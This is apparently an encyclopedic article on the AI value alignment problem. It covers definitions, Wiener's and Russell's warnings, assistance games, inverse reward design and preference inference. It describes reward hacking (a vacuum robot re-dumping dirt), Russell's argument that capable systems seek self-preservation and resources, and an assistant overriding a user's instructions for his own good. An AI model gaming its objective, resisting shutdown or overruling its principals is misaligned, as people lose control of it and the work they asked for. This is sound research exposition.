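# The value alignment problem: its definition as a gap between specified and true objectives, and whether it is central to AI safety

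## The definition and where it came from

The value alignment problem arises when people give an artificial intelligence (AI) system an objective that does not match what they really want. The system may then do exactly as instructed and still produce a bad result. Computer scientists, philosophers and AI companies work on the problem, often under the name "AI alignment", though they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

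In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) say that value alignment problems arise when an AI agent's specified objectives "don't match the true underlying objective of its users". They add that people have widely argued the problem to be "one of the central safety problems in AI". They support a similar remark a few lines later by citing two books, one by the writer Brian Christian and one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The remark therefore reports a view that well-known people hold, without establishing that the view is right.

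The definition applies to a system only if someone has specified an objective, a user has a true objective that the specified one ought to capture, and the two differ.

Each of these can be difficult to identify or define. When a system learns from many human ratings, nobody writes its objective down in a line of code. People may have no settled objective until somebody asks them for one. A system may have a designer, an owner, an operator and bystanders as well as a user, so it can be unclear whose objective counts. Two objectives can differ on paper but lead to the same action in every case that comes up, so it is unclear how large a mismatch has to be before it counts as a problem. The 2023 wording also makes a choice by giving several "users" a single "objective".

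### Terms and two examples

In this literature, an *agent* is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a program that trades shares. Its *objective* is the goal its actions serve. Engineers often write the objective as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action. Economists use the term "utility function" for much the same thing. *Optimisation* is the search for the actions that make this number as large as possible. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure, as exam marks are for learning. A *principal*, a term from economics, is the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts, as an employer is for an employee.

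Chatbot developers rarely write the whole reward function by hand. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The specified objective is therefore a prediction of what the raters would prefer, and the raters' approval is a proxy for what users want.

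*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with two examples that appear throughout the field. In the first, King Midas wishes that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. In the second, from the AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The best strategy under that rule is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

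Suppose the robot earns one point for every gram of dirt it picks up, and the floor holds fifty grams. Ordinary cleaning earns fifty points. If the robot then empties its bag onto the floor, it can earn another fifty on each further pass until the battery runs out. This is the best solution to the problem as the designer wrote it, but the owner wanted a clean floor. Dirt collected was a decent proxy for that as long as the robot couldn't put dirt back on the floor. Rewarding the state of the floor instead of the act of cleaning would close this loophole but might leave others, since the robot could also keep the floor clean by keeping the family out of the room.

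Midas suffers from a wish he made himself. In the vacuum robot example, one person writes the rule and another lives with the result, so it is less clear whose objective the robot has failed to meet.

### From Wiener to Russell

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, described the problem in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that machines must therefore always remain under control. He cited checkers programs that adjusted their play from the record of earlier games and could clearly outplay their programmers after ten to twenty hours.

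Wiener's simplest example is a bottle factory. The owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of unsellable bottles, because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener also considers a learning machine that controls weapons. It cannot learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so it has to learn from a war game with rules for who wins. If those rules do not match what the country wants, Wiener warned, the machine may arrive at a policy that wins a "nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. The factory owner may have just been careless, but the military problem arises because training on real wars is too dangerous and someone has to decide how to score a substitute.

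Wiener's warning, which later writers quote, follows several stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In one of them, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was writing about machines whose actions cannot be undone and are complete before anyone has the information to intervene.

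Much of the essay concerns that condition. Machines may act faster than people can correct them, and being able to stop a machine does not help someone who cannot tell when to stop it. The owner of the bottle factory could have halted production at any time, but he did not know that he should. Wiener compared this situation to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he receives no signals about where his legs are.

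Later quotations of Wiener shorten his condition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the words about interference but omit the reason for them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which also traces the modern concern back to Wiener, keeps only the clause about purpose. The 2023 definition drops the condition, so a mismatch is a problem whether or not anyone could correct it in time. This makes the definition easier to apply, but it also removes Wiener's explanation of why a wrong objective should be dangerous, when so many are only nuisances that someone notices and fixes.

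The phrase "value alignment" was in print by 2002. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) started from the principal-agent problem in economics, which is how to delegate work to someone you cannot simply trust. They treated the user as the principal and a technological artefact as the agent, and offered a proof that the conditions necessary for trust between them can always be created. The agent's values differ from the user's, and it needs incentives, much as an employee does.

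Russell's use of the phrase in 2014 is closer to the present one. In *The Myth Of AI*, published on the website Edge, Lanier (2014) had argued that talk of machines taking over was a kind of religion that distracted people from real harms. Russell wrote a reply, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reproduced on its site. He said the concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". Quality here means how well the expected results score on a utility function that a human designer has presumably specified. His first worry was that this function may not match "the values of the human race", which are very hard to pin down at best. His second was that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

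Russell also explained how a small omission can do large damage. When an objective includes only some of the variables that affect an outcome, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Because the objective gives the omitted variables no weight, the system can sacrifice any amount of them for the slightest gain in a variable that counts. If people care about one of the omitted variables, they may find the solution very bad. For example, a self-driving car whose only objective is a short journey would not add even one second to the trip to make its passengers more comfortable.

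As a remedy, he proposed changing the field's aim from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He thought researchers would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent machines if these were to work among people. In a later essay on Edge, he argued that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He complained that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the utility function as something supplied from outside. A researcher could then say that the decisions were excellent and only the utility function was wrong, as if that were someone else's responsibility.

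Two years after the reply to Lanier, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley turned the idea into a formal problem. Their 2016 paper defines value alignment as a cooperative game in which the human knows the reward function and the robot has to learn it. They too drew the comparison with economics, but they gave a different cause of misalignment from Shapiro and Schachter. They argued that a robot, unlike an employee, has no desires of its own, and that misalignment comes entirely from missing information, since anyone who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. Mechergui and Sreedharan credit this paper with establishing the modern form of the problem.

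### Whose objective, and what counts as a match

Different versions of the definition refer to different people's objectives. Wiener wrote of "we", of a factory owner and of a country. In 2014, Russell wrote that the utility function a designer specifies may not match the values of the human race. The 2016 paper begins with "the humans in its environment", but its mathematics includes only one human, and it mentions groups of people with competing objectives only as an extension worth considering. Mechergui and Sreedharan, who cite that paper for their definition, referred in 2023 to the agent's "human user".

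Other texts add more candidates for whose goals count. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, collect several definitions from the machine learning literature. One refers to the goals of the system's "designers". In another, developers tune a model to the norms of "their user community". OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, described models that give untruthful or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a common definition that refers to an AI's "human creators or operators". Hu (2026), in *Value Alignment*, lecture slides for a Stanford course, starts with agents that do what "we" really want, then notes that the earlier discussion left out everyone except the user.

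These differences affect whether a given system counts as aligned. A recommender system that was built to maximise clicks, and does so, is aligned with its designers' wishes. Yet some critics, as Jha and colleagues note, call such systems misaligned because they work against social cohesion or truthfulness. The critics and the designers could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it is aligned. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) therefore treats the choice of principals as a separate source of misalignment, alongside objectives and information, and asks for whom a system is aligned.

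Mechergui and Sreedharan deliberately avoid this dispute. They treat building moral agents and choosing a machine's values as separate from their own question, which is how to make a system pursue an objective that someone already has. *Expectation Alignment* (2024), a later paper from the same research group, likewise addresses only what the user expects and does not assess whether the user's wishes fit society's values. This is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, but it means that a system could satisfy the definition perfectly while serving a user whose objective harms everyone else.

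Definitions of alignment also disagree about what should be compared. The 2023 definition compares two objectives. According to the Singapore Consensus, scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so in practice alignment research tries to ensure that AI "behaves as intended". The two approaches agree for the vacuum robot, because anyone can read the faulty rule and watch the dirt go round. Researchers can also observe a large language model's behaviour, but they have no comparable rule to read that would tell them the goal behind it.

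The word "value" has also caused confusion. Many readers took Russell to mean moral values and asked what right scientists have to choose them. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that he means it in the technical sense, as a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", and that it would be better to speak of preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that research on value alignment rarely defines values and that many researchers use ready-made ones that come with their datasets and benchmarks.

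The broadest review of how the term is used supports the second complaint. For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched a large academic database for English-language computer science papers published up to November 2023. The search returned 734 papers. After screening these and adding others from bibliographies, they had 172 and analysed 85 in full. They found that researchers mostly shared a general idea of value alignment, but that the definitions were "diverse and often shallow" and some papers had none. Some researchers wrote of coordinating objective functions, probably influenced by the 2016 paper. Others stated a broad goal with little indication of how to reach it, and one group defined value alignment through preferences among norms.

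The reviewers' selection criteria make the finding more striking. At the full-text stage, they meant to keep only papers that both attempted a definition and discussed the difficulties of alignment. If definitions were thin or missing even in those papers, they are probably scarcer among all the papers that use the phrase. The evidence is limited because one person did all the coding and the cut-off leaves out three years in which the field has grown quickly.

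McKinlay and colleagues also found that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what AI should align with. They suggest treating values as general and abstract, goals as values applied to a particular situation, and preferences as rankings of the options. For example, someone may value health, have the goal of running three times a week, and prefer to stay home when it rains. Any of these could be the "true objective" in the definition, and a machine that served one could fail the others.

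The reviewers propose defining value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and machines, because values shift with context and over time. The mismatch definition is narrower, since it compares two objectives at one moment, but it can be tested on a particular system. The reviewers found that the field had no reliable baseline scenarios for comparing alignment methods, which they attributed partly to uncertainty about what value alignment is.

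## Formal versions of the mismatch

Formal versions of the definition differ on where the mismatch comes from. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the 2016 game mentioned earlier, it arises because the robot lacks information. In goal alignment, the user also has false beliefs about what the robot can do, which distort what the user asks for. A robot built to handle one problem may handle the other badly.

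### A game with a hidden objective

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would make those actions the best choice. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out two flaws in having a robot learn people's reward function this way and then act on it. A robot that watches someone get coffee every morning might learn to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts efficiently and ignores the robot, whereas a good teacher would stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate.

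Their alternative is a game played by a human and a robot. It has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. A parameter θ (theta), with a set of possible values, describes what the human wants, and the reward function depends on it. A prior gives the probability of each starting state and each value of θ, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Both players know these rules and receive the same reward, but only the human observes θ. Later papers call this an assistance game.

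Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so no extra rule is needed to encourage either. Games with hidden information are usually very hard to solve, since each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. This game is simpler because the only hidden information is θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ (the probability it assigns to each possible value), so the robot doesn't need to remember the rest of the history.

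The robot in this game does not receive a finished objective. The mismatch is the distance between the robot's belief about θ and the true θ, and it can shrink as the robot gets more evidence.

### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper illustrates the game with office supplies. θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the human values paperclips relative to staples, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. The human first makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

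On its turn, the robot does best by acting as if θ equalled the average of its belief about θ. Suppose the human makes whatever earns the most on her own turn, which the paper calls an expert demonstration. If θ is below 0.5, she makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 67.5, against 50 for the mixed batch.

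This goes wrong when she has almost no preference. At θ = 0.49, her two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 are worth 45.9, a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. At θ = 0.5, the total is 46 if she makes two staples and 51 if she makes one of each. All three of her options earn her 1, so an expert has no reason on her own turn to choose the informative one.

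The same arithmetic shows when she should teach the robot by choosing one of each. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ), or 51 for any θ. The mixed choice is therefore better than staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. It is better than paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. The robot has no reason to change its responses either. If she chooses two staples, it infers that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still its best response. If she chooses one of each, the average is 0.5, so 50 of each are worth 50, while 90 of one kind are worth 45. The two thresholds match the interval given in the paper.

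Averaged over all values of θ, expert demonstration earns 69, and teaching adds only about 0.27. Still, this one game is enough to prove that people do not always teach best by acting as they would alone, even when the robot expects them to act that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, and the robot estimated the reward better from the instructive demonstrations. An algorithm produced those demonstrations, so the result shows what a good teacher could achieve but not how people actually teach.

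### The objection about priors

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) objects that the game only moves the difficulty from specifying a reward function to specifying a prior over reward functions. The robot's performance depends on the quality of that prior. If the prior gives some possibility zero probability, no evidence can raise it. For example, if a car's designers leave passenger comfort out of the things people might want, the car cannot learn that its passengers want it.

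Leike and colleagues also questioned the assumption that the human observes θ. A human who could observe θ could tell the robot its value, and the robot could then be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In their view, much of the difficulty of alignment is that people are not aware of all their preferences.

Unlike a fixed reward function, a prior can be corrected by evidence as long as it gives the truth some probability, but the correction may come too late. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the shape that the human wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block either at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the human builds efficiently treats a side block as twice as likely if the human wants the first shape.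 If the robot initially gave that shape a probability of one third, seeing a side block makes the two shapes equally likely. If the initial probability was lower, the robot still favours the wrong shape and completes it with its next block, and no move by the human can prevent this.

The human can prevent it by choosing moves that inform the robot, provided the robot interprets them that way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that, in a class of games that includes this one, a single move can then reveal the goal, whatever the robot believed at first. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had reported a similar effect in a simulated kitchen. The robot expected salad, and a human who wanted soup corrected it by waiting for a turn, because anyone who wanted salad would have added spinach. With four recipes and a fairly rational simulated human, the pair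 cooked the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% with standard inverse reinforcement learning. When the human's choices were much noisier, the figures fell to 29% and 24%. The remedy for a poor prior is thus a good model of how the human behaves, which designers also have to supply.

### Larger games and learned priors

The early games were tiny because a planner had to consider every rule the human might follow. With ten possible recipes and four actions for each player, that comes to more than four million combinations at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed that the planner can instead work out the human's response to each robot plan, which leaves only the robot's four actions to search. The method also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

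In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled the game up to building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals, up from fewer than 20 in earlier work. They took the prior from a dataset of houses and built their model of the human partly from 18 recorded sessions with five people. Participants then built houses that the assistant had not seen in training and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the rest of the wrong blocks.

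This partly answers Leike and colleagues, since examples can supply a prior that nobody could write by hand. It does not answer their point about self-knowledge, because the researchers assigned the houses and each participant built the same one five times, so everyone knew exactly what they were trying to build. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a large set of written task descriptions as the possible goals. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The written description would then be a specified objective again, and the judge's reading of it would be a proxy.

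In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied the game to assistants that must decide whether to ask a question or act. Their program has a language model list possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. A language model simulated the users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that a trustworthy prior over intentions may not be available, and they use the model's guesses in its place. The objection therefore still applies, except that the prior now comes from a model's training data and is harder to inspect.

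*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that does not try to infer a goal. It completes predictable text, such as routine code, and leaves the important decisions to the person. Such an assistant needs no prior over goals, but it can help only with the predictable parts of the work.

### A written reward as evidence

An assistance game leaves out the central step in the ordinary definition, in which someone writes down an objective and gets it wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) includes that step and treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one. A designer has a true reward function in mind and writes a proxy that should lead to good behaviour in the environment where she expects the robot to work. The robot sees the proxy and infers which true rewards could have led her to write it. In the model,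 the probability that she chooses a given proxy rises exponentially with the true reward that a robot following it would earn in that environment.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target by dirt paths and stay off the grass. She never thinks of lava, and the places where she tests the robot have none. The robot would have behaved the same there whatever value she gave lava, so her reward function contains no information about lava's value. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava, while one that treats it as evidence of what Alice wants remains uncertain about lava's value.

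Uncertainty alone would not keep the robot safe. If it thought lava was as likely to be good as bad and maximised its average reward, it would still take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which avoids routes that might turn out very badly. In their simulated world, the cautious robot went around the lava. The same caution could also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are safe, such as a new footbridge.

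On this account, Alice's reward function is adequate for the world she imagined, and the error appears when the robot operates in a different one. To correct for it, the robot needs information about which world she had in mind and a prior over what she might want.

### Goals, plans and false beliefs

In 2023, Mechergui and Sreedharan removed rewards and probabilities to show that a problem would remain without them. In their setting, a state is a list of true facts, such as "the tea is ready". Each action requires certain facts to be true, and makes some facts true and others false. A goal is a set of facts, and a plan achieves it if all of them are true at the end. A stated goal is misaligned with the true goal if the robot could carry out a plan that achieves the stated goal but not the true one.

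For example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses some poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but the user wants good ones. The user suggests fetching a ladder, climbing it, taking the good leaves and making the tea, without knowing that the robot cannot climb ladders. The plan won't work, but it is evidence that the user wants the good leaves, because nobody would bother with a ladder to reach the poor ones.

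Under this definition, a single bad plan makes a request misaligned, even if the robot would never choose that plan. Almost every ordinary request is therefore misaligned, since asking for tea does not rule out breaking the teapot afterwards. A year later, *Expectation Alignment* used a narrower test, under which a reward function is misspecified only if at least one of the robot's best policies fails to meet the user's expectations. A mismatch then counts only if it could affect what an optimising robot does.

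Mechergui and Sreedharan's main thesis is that misalignment comes largely from users misunderstanding the machine. People choose a goal by imagining what the robot will do with it, so false beliefs about the robot lead them to specify the wrong one. Users of current AI agents can make similar mistakes. *SPEAR* (2026) gives the example of a user who expects an agent to remember their preferences when it cannot do so reliably.

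The definition does not mention the user's beliefs, so the thesis is a separate claim about causes. The tea example supports it only in part. The false belief about the ladder explains why the robot cannot follow the user's plan, but not why the user left out the quality of the leaves. The paper allows that the user may have just forgotten. The thesis would be true of almost every case, and explain little, if every failure of foresight counted as a false belief about the machine, including the failure to foresee that a vacuum robot might dump its dirt.

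### Asking the user

The robot starts its search for the true goal by simulating the user's plan as the user imagines it. This gives the end state that the user expects, and Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the true goal is among the facts in that state. If the robot can bring about all of these facts in its own way, it does so without asking the user. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, such as whether the user cares that it used a ladder.

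The order of the questions depends on estimates of how likely each fact is to belong to the goal and how much the answer would help settle whether the robot can do the job at all. A fact is more likely to belong to the goal if wanting it would make the user's plan look efficient. After a "no", the robot drops the fact and checks whether it can achieve everything that remains. After a "yes", it checks whether it can still achieve everything the user has confirmed, and stops if it cannot. For the tea, it needed an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible eight.

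Mechergui and Sreedharan proved that deciding whether a suitable plan exists within a given number of questions is "at least PSPACE-Hard", meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. They take this as a sign that goal alignment is difficult even in a simple setting. But their proof turns an ordinary planning problem into a goal alignment problem and allows enough questions to ask about every fact. Ordinary planning is already this hard, so the proof shows that alignment is no easier than planning, but not that misalignment adds difficulty.

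They tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, five from each of five domains. The robot needed no questions in 13 of them. One problem about a planetary rover took 29.3 questions on average, compared with 55 for asking about every fact. The method saved few questions in Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks. The five problems there took 26 questions in total, compared with 29 for asking about every fact. The researchers suggest that the method works best when the end state contains many facts.

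In the 13 problems without questions, the robot never found out what the user wanted. It did not need to, because it could produce everything the user expected, including side effects. The test also cannot show that false beliefs cause bad requests, because the researchers created the two separately. They made each request incomplete by deleting a random fact from the true goal, and they created the user's false beliefs by deleting conditions and effects from the robot's actions.

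The user was a program that always answered correctly, and the robot knew exactly what the user believed about it. A real robot would have to estimate those beliefs. If it got them wrong, it could predict the wrong end state and never ask about something the user wanted.

### When no reward function works

*Expectation Alignment* extends the argument to reward functions. A user starts with expectations, such as reaching one state and never entering another, and writes a reward function that would meet them if the robot worked as the user believes. In the paper's example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and a supervisor has confused the two. Any reward function the supervisor would accept makes the robot press the wrong switch. The paper concludes that there may be no single "true" reward function that fits both the user's beliefs about the robot and the real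 robot, and that inverse reward design fails in such cases because it looks for one.

The proof depends on the paper's definition of rewards, which attach to an action in a state. The robot cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can only reward the pressing of a switch. If the supervisor could reward being in the safe state, the same reward function would work whichever way the switches were wired. The paper makes a stronger argument that users leave out things they believe to be impossible. For example, someone who thinks a robot cannot jump onto the table will not tell it to stay off.

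In the paper's comparison on small grid worlds, a version of inverse reward design broke between about one and six expectations per problem on average, while the new method asked questions and guaranteed that it would break none. This is weak evidence against the original inverse reward design, because the researchers had replaced its inference step with a shortcut and it could not ask questions. The new method's guarantee requires the robot to know the user's beliefs in advance.

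### One human, one fixed objective

An assistance game assumes that both players know what the robot can do, so the user in the ladder example would never suggest climbing. Goal alignment allows the user to be wrong about this but assumes that the robot already knows about the mistake. In a real kitchen, a robot would have to infer both what the user wants and what the user wrongly believes from the same few words, and more than one combination could fit.

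Both approaches also assume one human with one fixed objective. In the 2016 game, θ never changes. In goal alignment, the user answers every question from the same hidden list of facts. Neither can represent two people in a household who want different things, or a user who has not yet decided what they want.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a version of the game in which the human's preference can change from one round to the next. Their algorithms run efficiently and, over many rounds, earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different are the same. The guarantee holds only if the whole sequence of preferences is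 fixed before play begins. They also prove that there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

People's preferences can depend on earlier rounds in this way. In another example from *SPEAR*, a user lets an agent charge a personal card "this time" because the company's payment account is unavailable. The agent proposes the card again, the user accepts because it is convenient, and the workaround becomes routine. A robot that learned θ from those choices would infer that the user prefers to pay personally, although its own suggestions helped create the habit.

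## What a user's true objective could be

In the formal models, the human has a true objective, such as θ or a hidden list of facts, and the robot has to find it. The models leave open what kind of thing a true objective is. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, considers six things a system could align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. For most everyday requests, all six lead to the same action, but they lead to different actions when someone asks for help with a habit that harms him.

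### One request, six targets

Suppose Tom tells his assistant to move £200 every Friday from the savings account he shares with his wife to his betting account.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to move money out of his account every Friday. An assistant that aligns with his *instructions* does so even when the mortgage payment is due the next morning and the account holds only £210. Gabriel objects that it is very hard to state a broad goal precisely enough for a machine that takes words literally, and he uses King Midas as an example.

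Tom meant to have some fun with money the household could spare. An assistant aligned with his *intentions* (close to what other researchers call intent alignment) therefore skips that Friday and makes the transfer on the others. Gabriel supports work on this but doubts it is enough. A fast system may face choices its user has formed no intention about. Intentions can also rest on mistakes, as Tom's does if he believes he roughly breaks even.

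*Revealed preferences* are the ones an observer infers from behaviour. On most Fridays Tom loses the £200 and transfers another £300 by midnight, so an assistant that follows his revealed preferences sends £500 at the start. Gabriel points out that behaviour gives little evidence about rare situations, such as emergencies. He also questions why people's choices should have any authority. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or impatience. Some want to control or hurt others, and people who have always had little may learn to want little.

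*Ideal preferences* are what Tom would want if he were informed and reasoned well. If he saw that he had lost £14,000 in a year, he might cut the transfer to £20 or close the account. But someone has to decide how to correct the preferences Tom actually shows. Gabriel also cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal. Tom could know exactly how much he had lost, reason perfectly and still carry on betting. Some philosophers reply that a rational person would not pursue worthless goals, such as spending a lifetime counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals are worthwhile.

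If the target is Tom's *interests*, the assistant refuses the transfer and helps him stop, whatever he says. Gabriel finds this target attractive because people largely agree on the core of a good life, such as health, security and relationships. However, stealing might be in someone's interest even if they have no right to steal. The target also leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether future people and animals count.

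Finally, the assistant could align with *values* and do what it morally ought to do by the standards of an individual or a society. On a common view, Tom may waste his own money but not his wife's, so the assistant would make the transfer from his personal account but not from the joint one. A community that condemns gambling would want it to refuse. Gabriel prefers this target because moral principles can combine the other targets, for example by letting people direct the system unless someone else gets hurt. He admits that someone has to choose the principles, and he looks for procedures that would be fair to people who disagree.

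So an "aligned" assistant could send £200, £500 or nothing on the same Friday, or take the money from a different account. Mechergui and Sreedharan's phrase, the "true underlying objective of its users", fits intentions and both kinds of preference, but it fits interests and values badly. If an assistant blocks the transfer for Tom's own good, or for his wife's, he may reject that even after careful thought, and calling it his true objective would hide a decision to overrule him.

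Developers often combine these targets without saying so. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites the popular goal of making AI "helpful, honest, and harmless", where "helpful" presumably refers to usefulness and "harmless" to a moral standard. It adds that training from human feedback treats deep moral commitments and superficial preferences alike.

### Separating wants from mistakes

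Even if everyone agrees that ideal preferences are the right target, the assistant must still work out from Tom's behaviour what he would want if he made no mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone cannot determine this, however much of it the assistant sees.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process that turns what the person wants into actions, including the person's biases. The result is a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π perfectly and has to recover R. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

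Tom's betting therefore has at least three explanations. He may love betting and pursue it sensibly. He may hate it and be so irrational that he always does what he likes least. Or he may want nothing and act from habit. All three predict the same bets in every situation, so watching him longer cannot show which is right. Inverse reinforcement learning also has a milder ambiguity, since many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. An observer can largely resolve this ambiguity by watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments, but not when the person's rationality is unknown.

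Scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. The paper's main result is that simplicity does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce Tom's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The explanation "He wants nothing and just does this" is barely longer than that program. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also turns an explanation into its opposite, with very little extra code. Preferring simple explanations therefore does not show us whether Tom wants to win money or lose it.

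They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is much longer. It would have to include the exact strength of each bias and details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result also depends on using a programming language in which basic steps like reversing a sign take little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand. Alice's cards are so good that only one possible hand could beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, yet both lead her to call. In practice, we could try to tell these goals apart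 by watching her play when she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we already rely on many assumptions about other people when we interpret their behaviour.

This reply also suggests a solution. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them would be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

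In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose one such assumption, *resource rationality*, which is that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Many errors then seem to result from reasonable shortcuts, and it becomes very unlikely that a man always does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that explaining biases as adaptations to ancestral environments assumes that human goals are roughly those that evolution selected for.

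Other researchers add different assumptions or data:

- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If an observer assumes only that the person's performance approaches the best possible over time, the observer can learn the preferred action in each situation and nothing more about the preferences. Assuming that better actions are chosen more often, according to a fixed formula, makes it possible to estimate the whole reward function. The paper concedes that this formula does not capture the limits of human reasoning.
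- *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the problem as economists do. Choices alone do not reveal what people want, what they believe and how much they care about the future. If one of these is known, the others are easier to find. For example, if a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, an analyst can study what the player believes about the chances.
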